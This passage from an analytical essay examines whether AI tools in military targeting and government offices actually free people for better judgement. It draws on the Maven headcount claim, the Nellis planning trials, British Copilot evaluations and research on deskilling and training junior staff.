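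Steckler thinks the Army valued drones too little, treating them as accessories for helicopter pilots instead of rethinking how to fight with them, so too much faith in machines doesn't explain this failure. The crews knew the Shadow didn't work, just as many officers in Vietnam knew the body count was false. In both cases the institution had people who could see the problem, but it rewarded them for reporting something else.

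## The argument that automation frees people for harder decisions

Defenders of delegation answer nearly all of these worries with the same argument, that machines do the dull work so people get more time to think. In National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use*, an official at US Special Operations Command says that AI should relieve troops of mundane work and enhance their judgement without replacing it. A written ministerial statement to the UK Parliament (2025) describes AI tools as "liberating civil servants".

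Defenders of automation can make this argument and still agree with critics that judgement matters most. An officer who spends most of the day collecting data and filling in forms has little time left for judgement. Software can take over the forms without being able to judge, which gives the officer time to re-examine a doubtful target, consider how the enemy will interpret the strike, or call someone who knows the town. The officer also gets more of the practice at judging that critics fear people will lose.

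The argument needs four premises:

1. The machine saves time, even after people have prepared its data and checked its output.
2. The time stays with the same people.
3. They spend it on judgement.
4. The routine work was not what taught them to judge.

### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known evidence of time saved is a claim in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). The paper reports that about 20 people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

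The corps did this in exercises that start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell faced a real enemy. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise. The comparison includes no measure of performance, so the two cells may have been equal in speed, accuracy or the number of targets they handled.

The two headcounts may not count the same kinds of people either. The 20 are the people in the corps's own cell, while the 2,000 seem to include people who supported the cell from outside. The 20 also don't seem to include any of Maven's developers. At least 21 companies helped to develop Maven, and soldiers went back to the developers when changing weather made its image recognition worse. Kahn and colleagues, citing Probasco, write that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, but Probasco's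 hundredfold difference is in staff.

Some of the saving is surely real, and even a ratio of ten to one would be impressive. Without Maven, the Army units that coordinate artillery had no easy access to satellite images and moved each request along by hand.

### The Nellis experiment

The Nellis trial tested planning itself, and software wrote better plans than people, and did so faster. The US Air Force ran the trial in downtown Las Vegas in autumn 2025. Six companies and one Air Force team brought planning tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the official account.

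The headline figures, 97% viable plans for software and 48% for people, compare the best of several tools with the typical performance of people the organisers were trying to overload. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, described the conditions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Most participants knew air operations, but they had an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants received about 20 pages of background beforehand, but forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure.

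The result leaves out the time that the best tool's supplier spent preparing the data, and it covers only part of the job. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that proposing plans is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. If each step took people 19 minutes, as this one did, cutting one step to a minute would save about 7% of the total. Software may also speed up the other 12.

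Checking takes time too. In an earlier experiment in the series, the tools wrote ten plans in about eight seconds while people wrote three in 16 minutes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the machines' plans would not have worked, for reasons only an expert would notice, such as the wrong sensor for the weather. According to the Air Force's own account, on the Air University website, the software was as accurate as people, and two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An expert who spent one minute on each solution would need 100 hours to check one company's output. In practice, software would pick the few solutions that a person sees, so the time saved depends on how much that person trusts the selection.

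### Three trials in British government offices

The measured savings are smaller in offices. Three British evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, each made a different comparison.

The largest trial, the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), gave Copilot to 20,000 government employees for three months. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, based on their own guesses at how long the same work would have taken without it.

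The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) measured time savings using diaries in which users recorded every task they did with the assistant. The evaluators counted time as lost if the user had thrown the output away or had done the task only because Copilot was there. This cut the average saving on data analysis from two hours a task to 0.6 hours, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour. The evaluators also watched 11 people work. Those with Copilot summarised reports in under 13 minutes, against almost 42 for those without, but were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the saved time had raised productivity, although they had collected little data on this.

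Only the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) had a large comparison group. It compared 1,716 users with 2,535 colleagues without the tool, adjusted for grade, type of job and interest in AI, and estimated that users saved 19 minutes a day. Staff had volunteered or been nominated for the trial, and they reported their own times. The 19 minutes is an average across eight routine tasks, including searching for information (26 minutes) and writing emails (25 minutes), so a user may have saved more or less than 19 minutes over a whole day.

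A study of Danish workers, which Tech.co's *Study* summarises, found that AI saved them about an hour a week, but new tasks that AI created often took up the time saved. The British trials ended by March 2025, and the agents in use at the end of 2026 can do far more, so time savings today are probably larger.

### Fifty spare hours

Suppose that ten analysts have 80 working hours between them each day and 40 possible targets to assess. Each target takes 1.5 hours of routine work, such as finding and lining up images, and half an hour of judgement. Software then cuts the routine work to a quarter of an hour, which frees 50 hours a day. The headquarters can use them in three ways:

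| | Targets a day | Analysts | Judgement per target | Judgement per analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 40 | 10 | 0.5 hours | 2 hours |
| More thought | 40 | 10 | 1.75 hours | 7 hours |
| More targets | about 107 | 10 | 0.5 hours | about 5.3 hours |
| Fewer analysts | 40 | about 4 | 0.5 hours | about 5 hours |

Defenders promise more thought about each target, but the same software could equally be used to handle more targets or employ fewer analysts. In either case, each target gets no more attention than before. The analysts who remain still spend more than twice as long judging, so their skill might well improve even though the care behind each strike stays the same, while the six who lose their posts get no practice.

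Assessing more targets may be the right choice if the extra ones are missiles about to hit a city. But if analysts wrongly approve 5% of the targets they assess, their errors rise from two a day to more than five. Pressure for more targets could also leave analysts less time to judge each one than they had before. If a commander wants 200 targets a day from the same ten people, they have nine minutes to judge each target.

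The time saved can also be split between assessing more targets and giving each one more thought. If a rule required a full hour of judgement for every target, the ten analysts could assess 64 a day, which is 60% more targets, with twice as much time to judge each one. The software makes such a rule practical, but someone has to impose it.

### What armed forces do with the time

Public evidence suggests that the US military is using automation to hit more targets with fewer people. Probasco reports that Army leaders hoped to use Maven to choose or dismiss a thousand targets in an hour. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that after the fast first day in Iran, US forces were still hitting 300 to 500 targets a day three weeks into the campaign. The comparison with 2003 is about needing 20 people instead of 2,000, and nobody offers it as evidence that the 20 gave their decisions more thought.

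This doesn't prove that each target got less thought than in earlier wars. No public record shows how long staff spent on a target in either case, and commanders may have wanted a fast first day whatever software they had. Still, the incentives favour volume. If Goldfarb and Lindsay are right that judgement becomes more valuable when machines make prediction easier, a headquarters ought to want more of it, but it can't count the thought given to targets the way it counts the targets themselves.

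Spare time also helps only if people use it to question the plan. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which one team had an assistant running on GPT-4o. The team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources, and the players took half an hour to notice. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and newer models may make fewer errors of this kind. But the players got a plan almost at once and did not use the time they saved to test it.

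### What offices do with the time

Civil servants give a more hopeful account. In the Department for Work and Pensions trial of Copilot, 89% of respondents said they put the saved time into other work tasks, and around 60% said they used it to plan or to improve the quality of their work (they could choose several answers). One said Copilot left more time for "my actual job", including strategy. In the cross-government trial, over 70% agreed that the tool cut mundane work and searching and gave them more time for strategic activities.

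"Other work tasks" could mean thinking through a policy or answering more emails, and people asked about a tool they like will probably remember the policy work. At the Department for Business and Trade, some users said they turned to strategic work, while others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime. Colleagues without the tool noticed no improvement in productivity.

People whose work is mostly judgement also seem to have gained least. Legal and policy staff at the Department for Business and Trade found Copilot less suitable for their work, and policy teams in the cross-government trial said it handled nuance and conflicting sources poorly. If that pattern holds, automation frees time mainly in administrative jobs, and the people who decide policy would gain time only if a department moved posts or work between the two groups.

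Records of computer activity are less encouraging than surveys. The software company ActivTrak analysed the activity of 164,000 workers at 1,111 employers. *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (Small, 2026) reports that after people began to use AI, their time on email and messaging more than doubled and their focused, uninterrupted work fell by 9%. Futurism's *AI Is Forcing Employees to Work Harder Than Ever* adds that the analysis covered 180 days before and after workers began to use AI, and that focused time stayed the same among people who didn't use it.

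People may turn to AI when their workload is already growing, which would produce the same pattern. Focused time also isn't the same as judgement, since colleagues often settle difficult questions by talking. But an eight-month study of a 200-person American technology company suggests how people lose focused time. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, observed and interviewed its staff. According to Counts's summary, generative AI didn't free up time, because employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked into more hours of the day, often without being asked. An employer that wants its staff to think more may therefore have to stop them from filling the time AI saves with more work.

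The gains may also go to people other than those who did the routine work. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model how language models affect jobs such as office administration. In their model, workers who specialise in processing information leave and lose pay, while those who are good at coordination or dealing with customers stay and earn more. Likewise, once software reads a targeting cell's raw imagery, the cell may need someone other than the person who was best at reading it.

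### When the machine takes the expert part

The argument that automation frees people for harder decisions assumes that machines take over the easy part of a job. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare one American office job where computers did this with another where they did the opposite. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping and kept the problems that need training. Inventory clerks were left with counting and carrying after computers took over the tasks that had required knowledge, such as checking stock against records.

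| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation. Autor and Thompson explain the pattern by how many people can do the remaining work. When a job loses its easy tasks, fewer people qualify for it and pay rises, while losing its expert tasks lets more people qualify and lowers pay. They tested this on 303 occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018, scoring the expertise each task required by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. Pay and employment moved as they expected. They acknowledge that employment in a job like accounting could also fall because its workers become so productive that employers need fewer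 of them.

In an article from MIT Sloan, Thompson uses taxi drivers as an example of the second kind of change. Satellite navigation made knowledge of the streets unnecessary, so there are now many more drivers, and they earn less. He also sees a benefit in people being able to enter professions whose hardest parts used to keep them out. An army that has to train thousands of recruits quickly might want this benefit.

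Armed forces pay by rank, so wages are a poor guide to how automation affects a targeting cell, but we can still ask which tasks the software takes over. If it copies coordinates from one system to another, the analyst keeps the difficult part of the job. Software that recognises launchers in poor footage, or drafts the whole plan, does the difficult part itself and may leave the analyst with little to do beyond pressing a button. The same product can have both effects, on different people in the same room. The Army's decision to staff Patriot with less experienced crews after 1991 seems to resemble what happened to the inventory clerks.

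Autor and Thompson's model fits military work badly in one respect. They assume that once a machine does a task, nobody needs the expertise for it any more. That may be true of adding up a ledger, but when a machine writes a plan, somebody still has to notice if it relies on the wrong sensor for the weather, and a person who has never written a plan probably won't. A headquarters could look at what its staff now do, conclude that the job has become easy, and fill it with people who can't check the machine.

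### How beginners learn to judge

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the Las Vegas experiment, called some of the software's plans "80% solutions" and a good foundation. Nguyen could supply the rest because of training and experience in planning by hand. A lieutenant who joins after the software arrives may not gain the same experience, because the only plans they see may already be 80% finished.

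How much this matters depends on which routine work disappears. Retyping coordinates doesn't teach anyone to judge a target, but a beginner who spends months looking at raw footage learns what an ordinary street looks like and can then tell when something is out of place. Writing the first draft of an assessment probably teaches even more, for the same reason that the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study learned from errors they had to fix themselves. No study cited here has followed junior analysts or staff officers to see which of their tasks taught them to judge, so an army that automates routine tasks has to guess which ones its people need to learn from.

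The number of beginners needed is easier to estimate. If the headquarters needs only four analysts after automation, and each serves for ten years, it must produce a new expert every two and a half years. If a beginner takes five years to become as good, it needs two beginners in training at any time, or up to four if half of them leave. The staff of ten therefore shrinks to between six and eight, which saves two to four posts rather than the six first suggested.

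Two of those beginners, with 16 hours a day between them, could still assess eight of the 40 targets entirely by hand. They would get the practice their seniors had, and the headquarters would get an independent check on a fifth of the software's work. A budget office would see two people doing what a machine does faster, so the headquarters would have to justify their jobs as training and inspection.

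### Smaller, more expert staffs

*The Machine Staff*, a War on the Rocks essay recommending smaller headquarters, accepts that some of the time saved should lead to job cuts among the people who produce information. The remaining officers would question analyses instead of producing them.

Part of the case for using automation to shrink a headquarters is that a smaller one is more likely to survive. A large headquarters needs vehicles, generators and radios, which help an enemy find it. A small one gives off fewer signals and can split up and move, as Ukrainian command posts have learned to do. The remaining officers would also have more expertise on average, which would raise their standing.

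The essay acknowledges that staff may trust the machine too much and lose practice at working without it. A small staff also has nobody to spare if it loses a section chief during a crisis. An enemy could feed the system decoys and false signals, and a headquarters with too few analysts would process them quickly without catching the deception. The essay describes China as an attractive target for this tactic, since its procurement documents present such software partly as a way to make up for weaknesses among its officers.

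Wilcox and Metcalf think it is too early to reorganise staffs around AI. In their experiments at the War College, language models could not reliably calculate, reason about geography or remember earlier work, but those models are now well out of date. Their advice on training has held up better than those results. They say planners should think about a problem before giving it to a machine, and should practise making the models fail before relying on them.

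*The Machine Staff* proposes that the Pentagon test the idea in one headquarters first. A trial could show within months whether a small staff catches planted errors and can still plan with the network down. It would take much longer to show whether the staff can produce its own successors, because all its experienced officers would have learned to plan before the software arrived.
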